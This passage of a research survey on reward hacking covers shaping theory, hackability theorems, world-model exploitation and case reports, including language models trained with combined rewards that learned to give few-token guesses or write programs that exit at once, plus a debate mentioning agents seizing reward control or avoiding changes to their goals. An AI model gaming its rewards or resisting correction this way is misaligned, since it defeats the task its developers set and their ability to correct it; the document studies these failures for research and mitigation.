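It isn't easy to tell from individual rewards whether a change keeps the ranking of policies intact. At γ = 0.99, the old rewards of 1 for stepping forward from the start and 0 for stepping back fit a potential of −50.25 in the starting cell and −49.75 in the middle. But the last step to the goal would then have to give a shaping reward of 49.75, and the old rule gave 1. So a positive reward can be the mistake because it is too small.

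Parr mentions that practitioners sometimes leave out the discount and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The sum then no longer cancels. Besides the constant, it leaves an extra reward at every later step, equal to (1 − γ)/γ times the potential of the agent's current state, or about 1% of that potential at γ = 0.99. With Φ = −distance, this is a small penalty for being far from the goal and does no harm in the corridor, but with large positive potentials it rewards the agent for lingering.

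The theorem also means that adding a potential preserves a bad ranking. If the designer had kept the +1 rule and added the potential to it, then at γ = 0.99 going straight would be worth 13.89 and circling 52.25. Both values are 2 higher than before, so circling still ranks higher. The repair worked because the potential *replaced* the faulty progress reward, leaving a base reward given only for arrival.

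### Endings and starting values

At each step, the shaping reward subtracts the potential that was added at the step before. When an episode ends, no later step subtracts the last potential, so it stays in the return. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require a potential of zero in every terminal state and wherever a time limit cuts a training episode short.

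In the thirty-step car trip, the rewards are again −1 a step and +5 for arriving, but the crash penalty is now −40. Without discounting, driving totals −25, which is better than the −40 for crashing at once. To save fuel, the designer sets Φ to the fuel left in the tank, which falls from 30 to 0 over the trip. Driving then loses 30 in shaping reward and totals −55. Crashing on the first step, before the car has used any fuel, loses nothing and still totals −40, so it becomes the best policy. If both endings have a potential of zero, both policies lose 30, and driving is again better by 15 points.

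The same requirement means that shaping can't favor a good ending over a bad one. Müller and Kudenko note that the incentive to end in the goal state has to come from the original reward. They also point out that, contrary to a common assumption, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in an episodic task, because the terminal potential has to be zero. The car that crashed to escape its −1 per step is an example. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c is harmless, since it is the same as shaping with a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ).

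Shaping keeps the ranking of policies, but how fast an agent learns also depends on its initial value estimates. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora for agents that keep a table of Q estimates. One agent starts with zeros and receives shaping rewards. Another receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. If both go through the same experience, their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s), so they rank the actions in every state identically. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about the value of each state. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks.

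Müller and Kudenko tested other starting values for the Q estimates on a 25-by-25 grid, using the ideal potential V\*. With the estimates all at 1 or all at −1, the agent hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps. Starting at 0, it converged fast but took much longer to become stable, and starting at 0.01 removed that problem. When the estimates start at −1, the first action the agent tries usually looks better than the untried ones, even if it is a poor action, because its shaped reward is only slightly below zero. When they start at 1, every action turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try them all. The theorem holds in all these cases, but with poor starting values even the ideal potential can be nearly useless in practice.

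One proposal is to shift the potential by a constant in all non-terminal states to match the starting estimates. A shift that adds b to every ordinary reward also adds b/(1 − γ) to the reward for entering a terminal state. At γ = 0.99 that is 100 times b, which can make all endings look attractive or all look bad early in training.

No shift can make all the step rewards look right. If the current potential is 100 and γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential by less than about 1.01 gets a negative shaping reward. A reviewer checking steps one at a time would call this a bug, but it doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

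### Turning advice into potentials

Much of what people know about a task concerns actions ("go right or down") and doesn't translate easily into potentials. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) shows how the obvious translation fails. Suppose an expert wants to encourage action a in state s and sets Φ(s, a) = 1 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. Taking the action then moves the agent from potential 1 to potential 0, so the agent loses a point.

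Their method learns the potential instead. The expert writes any reward function R† as advice, and the agent learns a second value function Φ alongside its ordinary Q estimates, using −R† as the reward. At each step the agent receives an extra reward equal to γ times the newest Φ of the next state and action, minus the earlier Φ of the current state and action. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with advice to move right or down. An agent that received the advice as plain extra reward got worse over time because it found a loop that gave it reward. The agent with learned potentials reached the goal sooner than one without advice. They claimed that if Φ started at zero, the advice could never change the optimal policy.

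But they also proved that once Φ has settled, the expected shaping reward equals the advice itself. The agent is then in effect maximising the task reward plus an arbitrary second reward, which should be able to change the best policy.

Shaping with a potential Φ(s, a) that changes during training can change the ranking of policies. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2020) located the error in the original proof of policy invariance. Shaping lowers the value of each action by the *current* Φ(s, a), but the proof used the initial one. Setting the initial value to zero removes this term only at the first step. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential that depends on the state alone may change during training. This is harmless because the current Φ(s) lowers the value of every action in a state equally. When Φ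 also depends on the action, it can lower some actions more than others and so reorder them.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a two-by-two grid with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent with learned potentials never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding the current Φ back before choosing an action fixed that. But when the expert gave good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Φ becomes more negative as good advice accumulates, so the amount added back is more negative than the amount that entered the rewards earlier. The difference penalizes the actions the expert recommended.

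Their alternative doesn't change the reward. The agent learns ordinary Q values and adds the advice only when choosing actions, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over a fixed number of episodes. Because the advice eventually disappears, bad advice can only delay learning the optimal policy. Good advice sped up learning on the larger grid and on balancing a pole on a cart. However, they tuned the fade-out to the quality of the advice, with 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one in the small grid, which a designer can't do without knowing whether the advice is good.

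### When the proxy is not just an addition

Potential-based shaping is safe because it adds to a reward that already ranks policies correctly. Bahrpeyma stresses that reward models learned from human feedback and program-generated reward code usually replace the task reward, so they don't inherit this guarantee. This raises the question of how far a proxy can differ from the true reward before it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *equivalent* if they rank all the policies under consideration identically, and call a reward function *trivial* if it gives every policy the same return. They ask whether a proxy can be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

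Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it misses some differences between cleaning plans but never reverses one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that assigns every room the same value can also be hackable or unhackable, depending on the true values. If it gives 1 for each room, it is unhackable when the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together, and the proxy ranks it lower.

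These conclusions assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also choose at random, and take the first proxy, which rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. One that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The first robot does better on the proxy but worse on the true reward, so this proxy is hackable once the robot can randomize, even though it was safe for the eight fixed plans.

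Linearity explains why this always happens. Let N^π(s, a) be the discounted number of times that policy π is expected to take action a in state s. Then

J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × N^π(s, a)

This is like a shopping bill, with rewards as prices and visit counts as quantities. If two price lists aren't proportional, some small change to the basket, such as a little more of one item and a little less of another, will raise the bill under one list and lower it under the other. So if the shopper is free to make any small change, two lists can agree on every comparison only if one is a positive multiple of the other.

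An agent can't leave a state more often than it enters it. This restriction allows potential-based shaping to change individual rewards in a way that cancels out when any two policies are compared. Apart from potential-based shaping and rescaling, any change to a non-trivial reward function either reverses some comparison between policies or makes the new reward trivial.

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes this precise. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning a policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. The theorem still applies if a designer considers only good policies because a competent learner won't produce bad ones. The policies within a fixed distance of the best return contain an open set, however small the distance,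 and so do the policies that almost always choose one action but explore a little.

Finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite world, allow more reward changes. Theorem 2 states that, for such a set, every reward function has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. One way to find such a proxy is to change the reward function gradually into its own negative. Every pair of policies with different returns must reverse order during this change. When the first pair is about to reverse, its two policies tie and no other comparison has reversed. The reward function at that point is the proxy.

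*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) made a small correction to the theorem. Skalse and colleagues required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. But if there are exactly two policies, every reward function ranks the first higher, ranks the second higher or ties them, and a reward function that ties them is trivial. The same problem arises whenever all the visit counts lie on one straight line, so the theorem has to exclude that case. Their broader conclusions still hold after the correction.

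A third theorem by Skalse and colleagues concerns *simplifications*, proxies that turn some differences into ties while keeping all existing ties. It gives a test for whether a simplification exists, and sometimes none does. Their example has two states and two actions, and so four deterministic policies. Only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies can come from a reward function. In each of those 12, exactly one pair of policies can be tied without making the whole reward trivial. So even where safe simplifications exist, there may be very few, and the theorems give no reason to expect that a proxy chosen for convenience will be one.

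They conclude that a reward function for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, will be hackable when treated as a proxy for broader human values, even if its designer hopes the two never conflict. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

### The right reward in the wrong world

An agent can go wrong in the same way with a perfect reward function. Many agents plan with a *world model*, a learned simulation that predicts the next state for each action. Suppose an agent can earn 10 by a road that takes ten steps or a shortcut that takes two, but failing on the shortcut ends the episode with no reward. At γ = 0.99, the road is worth 9.14, and the shortcut is worth 9.90 times its chance of success. If the real chance is 85%, the shortcut is worth 8.42 and the road is better. But an agent whose world model predicts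 97% will value the shortcut at 9.60 and take it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this *model exploitation* and defines it by analogy with hackability. Two world models are exploitable if some pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders under the two models. A *value inversion* is any such reversal, whether the rewards or the world models differ.

The shopping-bill argument doesn't carry over to transition probabilities, because returns are linear in the rewards but not in those probabilities. An error in a transition probability at one step affects where the agent is at every later step. Rewards can also take any value, while probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. The paper's proof uses the value landscape over policies, whose height in a finite world is always a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. Each of the two world models (or reward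 functions) gives such a landscape, and one can compare their directions of steepest ascent at any policy.

If the directions differ, some small step goes up in one landscape and down in the other, which is an inversion. Otherwise, the directions coincide at every policy in some open set. Because both landscapes are ratios of polynomials, this agreement must extend to all policies, so the two landscapes give the same ranking everywhere. Therefore, on any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial landscapes either rank all the policies identically or have an inversion. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 and its counterpart for world models are special cases of this result.

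Theorem 2 has no counterpart for world models when the set of policies is finite. The paper gives a world with two states and three policies in which one policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0 at every step and the third always falls in between. Their ranking is correct under every possible world model, so no pair of models is both unexploitable and non-equivalent. Only the existence claim fails here, since a wrong world model in this example can't mislead anyone about the ranking.

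### How large an inversion can be

Exact agreement is too much to ask for, so the paper also defines a tolerance. Two world models are *ε-exploitable* if some pair of policies has opposite orders under the two models and the gap exceeds ε under both. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest error in the world model's predictions, measured for each state and action as the total probability it puts in the wrong place. The *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. No ε-exploitation is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

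H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this *safe horizon* is 11 steps, or γ ≈ 0.91. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps. The formula can also be rearranged to give the largest inversion that a given error allows, which the table shows as a share of the highest possible return.

| Largest prediction error δ | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
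| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.3% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 9.0% | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

A simple example shows that the limit is tight. An agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a pit, where it earns nothing forever. One action is safe and the other leads to the pit 1% of the time, but the world model swaps the two. At γ = 0.99, always taking the safe action returns 100, and always taking the risky one returns 50.25. The model is wrong by only one percentage point at each step, but an agent that relies on it loses about half of its return.

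A lower γ therefore limits the damage from a wrong world model, just as it removed the corridor's loop, but it also makes the agent neglect distant results. The guarantee's condition is also hard for a designer to meet, because δ is the worst error over *all* states and actions. A world model learned from ordinary behaviour may be excellent on common states and have no information about rare ones. If it is completely wrong about even one of them, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps, or to a single step if ε is below 1.

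### Existence is not likelihood

These theorems don't show that training will ever come across a bad pair of policies, or that the difference between the two matters. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy gives rewards of 1, 1 and 0.999 for three rooms whose true value is 1 each. The proxy is hackable once the robot can act at random, but switching to a policy with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return by more than 0.001, and the best policy under the proxy is still to clean everything. The term "hackable" also covers the delivery robot with the faulty sensor, which fails at its job entirely.

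The definition is also symmetric, which Skalse and colleagues regard as its main weakness. It counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence of hackability, even though a learner that optimises the proxy is unlikely to find such behaviour. Their example is an agent that could solve climate change but is being trained to wash dishes. It would be odd to fault the dishwashing reward for not ranking solving climate change higher. They make an exception for simple behaviour of this kind, because an agent may learn it early in training, when its true return looks good, and then abandon it as the proxy return rises further.

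Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting each inversion by the probability of encountering it during training, which would require a theory of the path training takes. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and that only extensive empirical work can show how often hacking happens and how severe it is.

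## Experiments and case reports from simulated worlds

Even when a theorem proves that an exploit exists, it takes an experiment to show that an agent finds it. Since the 1990s, researchers have reported agents finding exploits, often because an agent did something odd while they were trying to build something else.

### Early cases

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Lecture slides on the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues quote Randløv and Alstrøm's account of their first attempts. Progress towards the goal earned a reward, but moving away from it cost nothing, and the agent ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

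The agent earns a reward on the half of each circle that leads towards the goal and receives no penalty on the other half. Suppose the reward is 1 for every metre the agent moves closer to a distant goal. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns about 60 per lap. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000 and ends the trip. An agent that circles instead passes that total on its 17th lap and can keep going.

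The same slides give an example in which a penalty for every step doesn't help. Each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward and a move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the agent can gain reward by going back and forth. Knox fixed the corridor with a reward of −1 per step, but this works only if the designer also removes the progress reward, or at least keeps it below the total step penalty for a lap.

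*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells a case from Ng and colleagues' paper in which a football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Touching the ball is a reasonable sign of involvement in the game, but every vibration counted as a new touch. A shot at goal would have sent the ball away and interrupted the rewards.

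The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a computer game in which players race boats around a course. Players earn points only for hitting targets laid out beside the route, not for progress along it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark. An agent trained on the game found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

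OpenAI also reports that the agent scored higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. These scores show only that circling beats an ordinary race. DeepMind (2020) goes further and describes circling as the optimal policy under this reward, but some other loop might score even higher.

OpenAI suggested letting the agent learn from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It didn't test any of these on the boat in its post, and it warned that the last could go wrong too. An agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might apply the same penalty where leaving the road is a disaster.

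Leike and colleagues (2017) built a much simpler boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The track is a ring of eight squares, four of which have an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. The designers want it to sail clockwise, and they measure its performance with a separate score that the agent never sees.

An agent that sails around the ring enters an arrow square on every second step, and so does one that steps on and off the same square. Both earn rewards of 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, and any penalty per move affects them equally, so their returns are the same for every discount factor γ. In CoastRunners, by contrast, looping earned strictly more than racing. Even here, though, an agent that sails properly but wastes one step in ten earns less than one that shuttles perfectly, so some bad policies earn more than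 some good ones. A penalty of 3 for leaving an arrow square backwards would fix this. Potential-based shaping on position wouldn't, because its rewards cancel over a full lap, apart from discounting.

To encourage exploration, designers may train a second network to predict what the agent will see next and reward the agent when the prediction is wrong. Forbes and colleagues describe experiments by Burda and colleagues, who put a television showing random images in a simulated maze. The agent became "addicted" to watching it. Ordinary scenery stops giving rewards once the network can predict it, but the random images kept giving rewards because they never became predictable. A programmer training an agent to play Pokémon accidentally ran into a version of the same problem, because some of the game's scenery is naturally noisy.

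### What selected cases can show

These cases show that ordinary learning algorithms can find exploits without help. The cause is also fairly easy to check, since anyone can work out from the reward rule why the behaviour produced reward. Like the anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected, these cases can't show how often exploits occur.

The stories also change in the retelling. Forbes and colleagues say that the bicycle rode in small circles near the goal, but in the original account it circled its starting point at a radius of up to 50 metres. They describe the boat as repeatedly crashing into obstacles, although the points came from the targets. DeepMind calls those points a shaping reward, which suggests that someone added them to help the agent learn, but OpenAI used the game's own score. This last difference matters because a designer who avoids adding progress rewards can still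 inherit them from somebody else's scoring system.

Finally, a single report can't show whether a better learner would have avoided the exploit or found it sooner. Testing that requires comparing different agents on the same reward function.

### More capable agents under the same faulty reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made this comparison in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated worlds: motorway traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these worlds, each paired with a true reward for measurement. They then varied the agent's capability by changing its network size, how finely it could control its actions, the noise in its observations and its training time.

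Some of the proxy rewards that Pan and colleagues tested include the right considerations with the wrong weights. Others measure the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of average journey time, or measure the right thing over too small an area, such as one stretch of the motorway. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four cases the fall was abrupt, with a visible change in behaviour at some threshold. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

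The clearest example is the traffic task with average speed as the proxy. The agent controls some of the cars and people drive the rest. A larger network learned to hold its own cars still, which let the human drivers go faster. This raised the average speed but also increased the average journey time.

The switch from merging to staying on the side road can be sudden. Suppose ten cars all travel at 15 metres a second when one of them merges from a side road. If that car stays on the side road instead, the other nine can travel at 25, and the average speed is 22.5. If it merges at 7 metres a second while the others still travel at 15, the average falls to 14.2. A learner that changes its behaviour gradually would have to pass through this lower average before reaching the higher one, so it may keep merging normally for a long time. An agent with more control, or with a network that can represent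 the whole manoeuvre, might switch directly to keeping the car on the side road, so that it never arrives.

A developer who tests a reward function on small agents first may miss an exploit that more capable agents would find. Proxy and true reward may rise together until agents reach a capability threshold, so the earlier results show no trend that would predict the divergence. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task in which a detector is given a trusted policy of moderate ability and must decide whether a new policy is behaving abnormally. They released several baseline detectors, and none was best on every task.

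Pan and colleagues chose the proxies to study failure, so the direction of the effect generalises better than the counts do. A better optimiser can make a fixed reward function more dangerous, so greater capability is not a general solution.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations to test their occupancy penalty, which limits changes in how often an agent takes each action in each state. They estimated these frequencies with a discriminator network similar to the one used in adversarial imitation learning.

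The discriminator receives equal numbers of steps from the new policy and the base policy and estimates the probability D that a step came from the new one. If it is accurate, D/(1 − D) is how often the new policy visits that state and action divided by how often the base policy does. The trainer subtracts a multiple of this ratio from the proxy reward, updates the policy, and then updates the discriminator to account for the change.

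The delivery robot with the faulty sensor was stuck 0.1% of the time under the base policy. A robot that stays stuck has a ratio of 1 to 0.001, or 1,000, at every step, so the penalty is large where the proxy is wrong. Subtracting 1 from the average ratio gives the χ² of 999 calculated earlier.

This safeguard doesn't require anyone to know which states have faulty rewards, but it discourages every unfamiliar state, including good ones.

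### Peaks that exist only in the estimate

An agent may also behave badly because it has misjudged the proxy return. Most algorithms estimate Q from experience, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high.

Suppose ten actions each have a true value of 0, and the estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sets the target for each estimate to the step reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state, so the error feeds back into the targets. If new errors of this size keep appearing in every state, the estimated value of a state settles at 1.54/(1 − γ), which is about 15 at γ = 0.9 and 154 at γ = 0.99, even though every state's true value is 0.

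One remedy for overestimated action values is double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010. It keeps two sets of value estimates, using one to choose an action and the other to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, the second set should not systematically overestimate the chosen action's value.

An agent that keeps acting in the world can also correct itself when it overrates an action. It tries the action, receives less reward than expected and lowers its estimate. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent cannot do this because it has to learn from a fixed set of recordings.

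Suppose the recordings from the corridor never show the agent jumping, an available action that earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is. At γ = 0.95, the true value of the middle cell is 11. If the network happens to assign a value of 20 to jumping there, the estimate for stepping forward from the start becomes 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20, instead of 11.45. The agent then walks to the middle cell and jumps forever, for an actual proxy return of 1.

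In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) trained a second agent with the same algorithm as a first agent, on the data the first was collecting. The second agent did much worse, because only the first could try the actions it wrongly preferred and learn from the results. Their solution restricts the agent to actions similar to those in the data. Other methods lower the value estimates for unfamiliar actions, which is the pessimism that *Pointwise or Pairwise* recommends for learned rewards.

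To tell such a failure from a real exploit, one can run the policy and add up the proxy rewards it receives. The CoastRunners boat did collect the points, whereas the jumping agent estimated a return of 20 but received 1. The distinction matters because more accurate value estimates would fix the jumping agent's error, but in the corridor at γ = 0.99, where the loop is truly worth 50.25, they would only help the agent find the loop.

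### Turner's objection

So far, "optimal" has described the policy with the highest return, whether or not training would find it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people infer far too much from optimality in this sense. He claims that reward generally won't be the main thing trained agents value, though they may care about it weakly, and that training generally won't produce the policy with the highest return. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without planning through a model of the world.

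Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. On his account, each press strengthens whatever computations produced the behaviour, which are probably about rubbish and bins and needn't involve the button. If the robot later becomes clever enough to understand the button, it can foresee that pressing it would strengthen the habit of pressing it, so less rubbish would end up in bins. A robot that cares about putting rubbish in bins would therefore leave the button alone.

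Turner rejects the objection that selecting for high reward must also select for agents that want reward. He argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the agent gets a reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also favours agents that seek red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success and produced humans, who mostly pursue other things.

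This part of the argument gives little reason to worry less about loops. The CoastRunners boat may have had no representation of its score. Training could simply have strengthened its tendency to steer towards targets, and it might have kept circling even with the scoring switched off. Its behaviour would still be a reward hack, even though the boat would not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

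Proofs that an algorithm will converge to the optimal policy generally assume that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner's example of an exploit is a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states before it, would eventually send the agent travelling to get the drug. But a real agent never sees most states, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The proofs therefore don't apply to real agents, and an agent that never tries the drug won't learn to seek it.

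In a comment on the essay, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that choosing whatever is expected to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, at least for an agent that understands its situation well, and that gradient descent should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He doubted that incomplete exploration could prevent this unless reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice.

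Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, defended a weaker version of Turner's claim. Early in training, reward and task completion may correlate closely enough that the agent comes to want to complete the task. If it is also fairly self-aware by then, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. He would say that the agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward, and that the outcome depends on the algorithm.

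Lukas Finnveden's comment comes closest to explaining how they differ. Byrnes's story is plausible if reward and task differ only in a few extreme situations that the agent can avoid, such as seizing control of the reward, but less so if they differ slightly all the time. An AI trained on human ratings can almost always do a little better by working out which answer the rater will like best. It can't escape this by avoiding particular situations, because every batch of training data pushes it somewhat towards pursuing the rating.

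Wei Dai suggested another route, in which an agent that receives its reward as an input becomes curious about the number. It might consider trying to increase it and decide not to. Training could then favour a slight change that makes the agent decide to try. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, objected that training can't favour a decision the agent never makes. Oliver Sourbut agreed that these methods can't reinforce an untried action, except when learning about other actions generalises to it. But he added that ensuring enough exploration is a major part of reinforcement learning, and he doubted that the simplest algorithms would be the first to reach advanced AI. Systems that use a model to look ahead can choose actions they have never tried.

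Turner's argument is strongest for exploits that are very different from ordinary behaviour, such as taking over the reward button. It is weak for the bicycle, the football robot and the boat, because their exploits consisted of actions they were already taking.

### When exploration reaches an exploit

How easily an agent finds an exploit depends heavily on the exploit's structure. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, a single detour already beats finishing, so the agent can find the endless loop by repeating a small improvement. Other exploits yield reward only when every step is in place. An agent choosing among four actions at random will hit on a particular sequence of five about once in 1,024 attempts. Every five additional steps multiply the attempts needed by about a thousand, so a sequence of ten takes about a million attempts and a sequence of twenty about a trillion.

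Agents can find long exploits that give no reward along the way, even though uniform random exploration would almost never find them. Agents don't explore that way, and they can reuse skills they learned for other purposes. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020) describe an example in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, where simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. After roughly 380 million games, the seekers learned to stand on a box and move it while on top, which let them ride over the walls. The designers had not expected the physics to allow this, and a developer who stopped training after 100 million games would have seen no sign of it.

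In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study a case in which a model is almost certain to discover an exploit. Developers often train a language model on the sum of a main reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity. Both can be legitimate, but short answers are easier to produce reliably than correct ones.

The mathematical model has three kinds of answer. The table uses the settings from the worked simulation, with correctness as the main reward and brevity as the auxiliary one. The true reward, in the last column, weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1.

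| Kind of answer | Chance of being correct | Chance of being short | Sum of the two rewards | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Achieves neither | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Aims at brevity | 10% | 100% | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Aims at correctness | 91% | 10% | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The simulation starts with a model that gives useless answers half the time, answers aimed at correctness 45% of the time and answers aimed at brevity only 5% of the time. At first the answers aimed at correctness become more common, because they do far better than useless ones and start out more common than those aimed at brevity, and the true reward rises. Once the useless answers have nearly gone, the model shifts to short answers because brevity has a small advantage of 0.09 over correctness, and the true reward falls.

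Li and colleagues prove that this happens from any starting point, as long as the main reward is harder to get and the rule for combining the two treats them alike. The proof covers GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. It follows the average update, in which even a very rare kind of answer has some influence, but a real run draws a limited number of answers. If the model starts by aiming at brevity once in a million answers and training draws 80,000 before the model changes much, there is a 92% chance that no such answer appears. Turner's objection to convergence proofs applies in that situation, but not when the starting rate is 5%.

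The experiments used Qwen and Llama language models with 1.7 billion to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming tasks. In most runs that combined rewards in the usual ways, the model stopped solving the task and relied on a single trick. Some models shortened their answers to a guess of a few tokens, and others wrote programs that exited immediately to earn a reward for speed. Reducing the weight of the auxiliary reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another.

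These are single-step hacks, so myopic training wouldn't remove them. Li and colleagues instead give the auxiliary reward only when the answer also earns the main one. To choose the main reward, they briefly train on each alone and pick the one that changes the model least, because they expect a reward with an easy shortcut to cause a large shift. This test picked correctness in every setting they tried. On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and a brevity reward, the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts was 58% with their method and 22% with simply adding the two rewards. Their method also produced answers 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

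The method still depends on the main reward being sound, because a wrong answer that passes the correctness check also earns the auxiliary reward.

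## How people give and write rewards

In many of the experiments so far, a researcher chose the faulty reward or inherited it from a game. People also produce faulty rewards by accident when they train an agent by hand, compare clips of its behaviour or write a reward function in code. The mistake is similar in all three settings. People tend to judge whether a step was good, and the learning algorithm then adds up those judgements.

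### Trainers who praise every good move

Some agents learn from a person who watches them and gives reward as they act. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone studied what happens when such an agent looks further ahead. Their trainers had two keys, one for +1 and one for −1. A program learned to predict the reward a trainer would give for each action in each state, and the agent used these predictions as its step rewards.

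The first experiment used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Nineteen people had taught this task to an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0. Knox and Stone trained new agents on the 19 resulting reward models, at 15 discount factors. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. At γ = 1, all 19 agents finished training with the worst possible score, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The γ = 1 agents had driven well early in training before their performance collapsed. Yet all 19 collected more predicted reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and each kept repeating a circuit.

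These trainers had taught a myopic agent, and they might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. In the second experiment, therefore, 42 online workers each trained an agent live at one of five discount factors. The agent had to cross a 30-cell grid, where the shortest route took 19 steps. It recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, so it nearly always followed the best policy for the rewards its trainer had given so far. A trainer succeeded fully if the agent reached the goal five times within 300 steps. Knox and Stone show the success rates only in a chart, but their significance tests are consistent with success for 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1.

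One possible explanation for agents failing to finish a task is that the reward contains *positive circuits*, which are loops of behaviour whose rewards add up to more than zero. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one, and an agent that maximises such a reward with no discounting (γ = 1) never finishes. The loops arise because trainers generally give more reward than punishment. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment.

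Harsher trainers did better, but half of those who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit. A positive circuit needs only one well-rewarded stretch and a way back to its start that incurs little punishment. Some trainers noticed that something was wrong, and one at γ = 0.9 complained that only the punishment key seemed to work.

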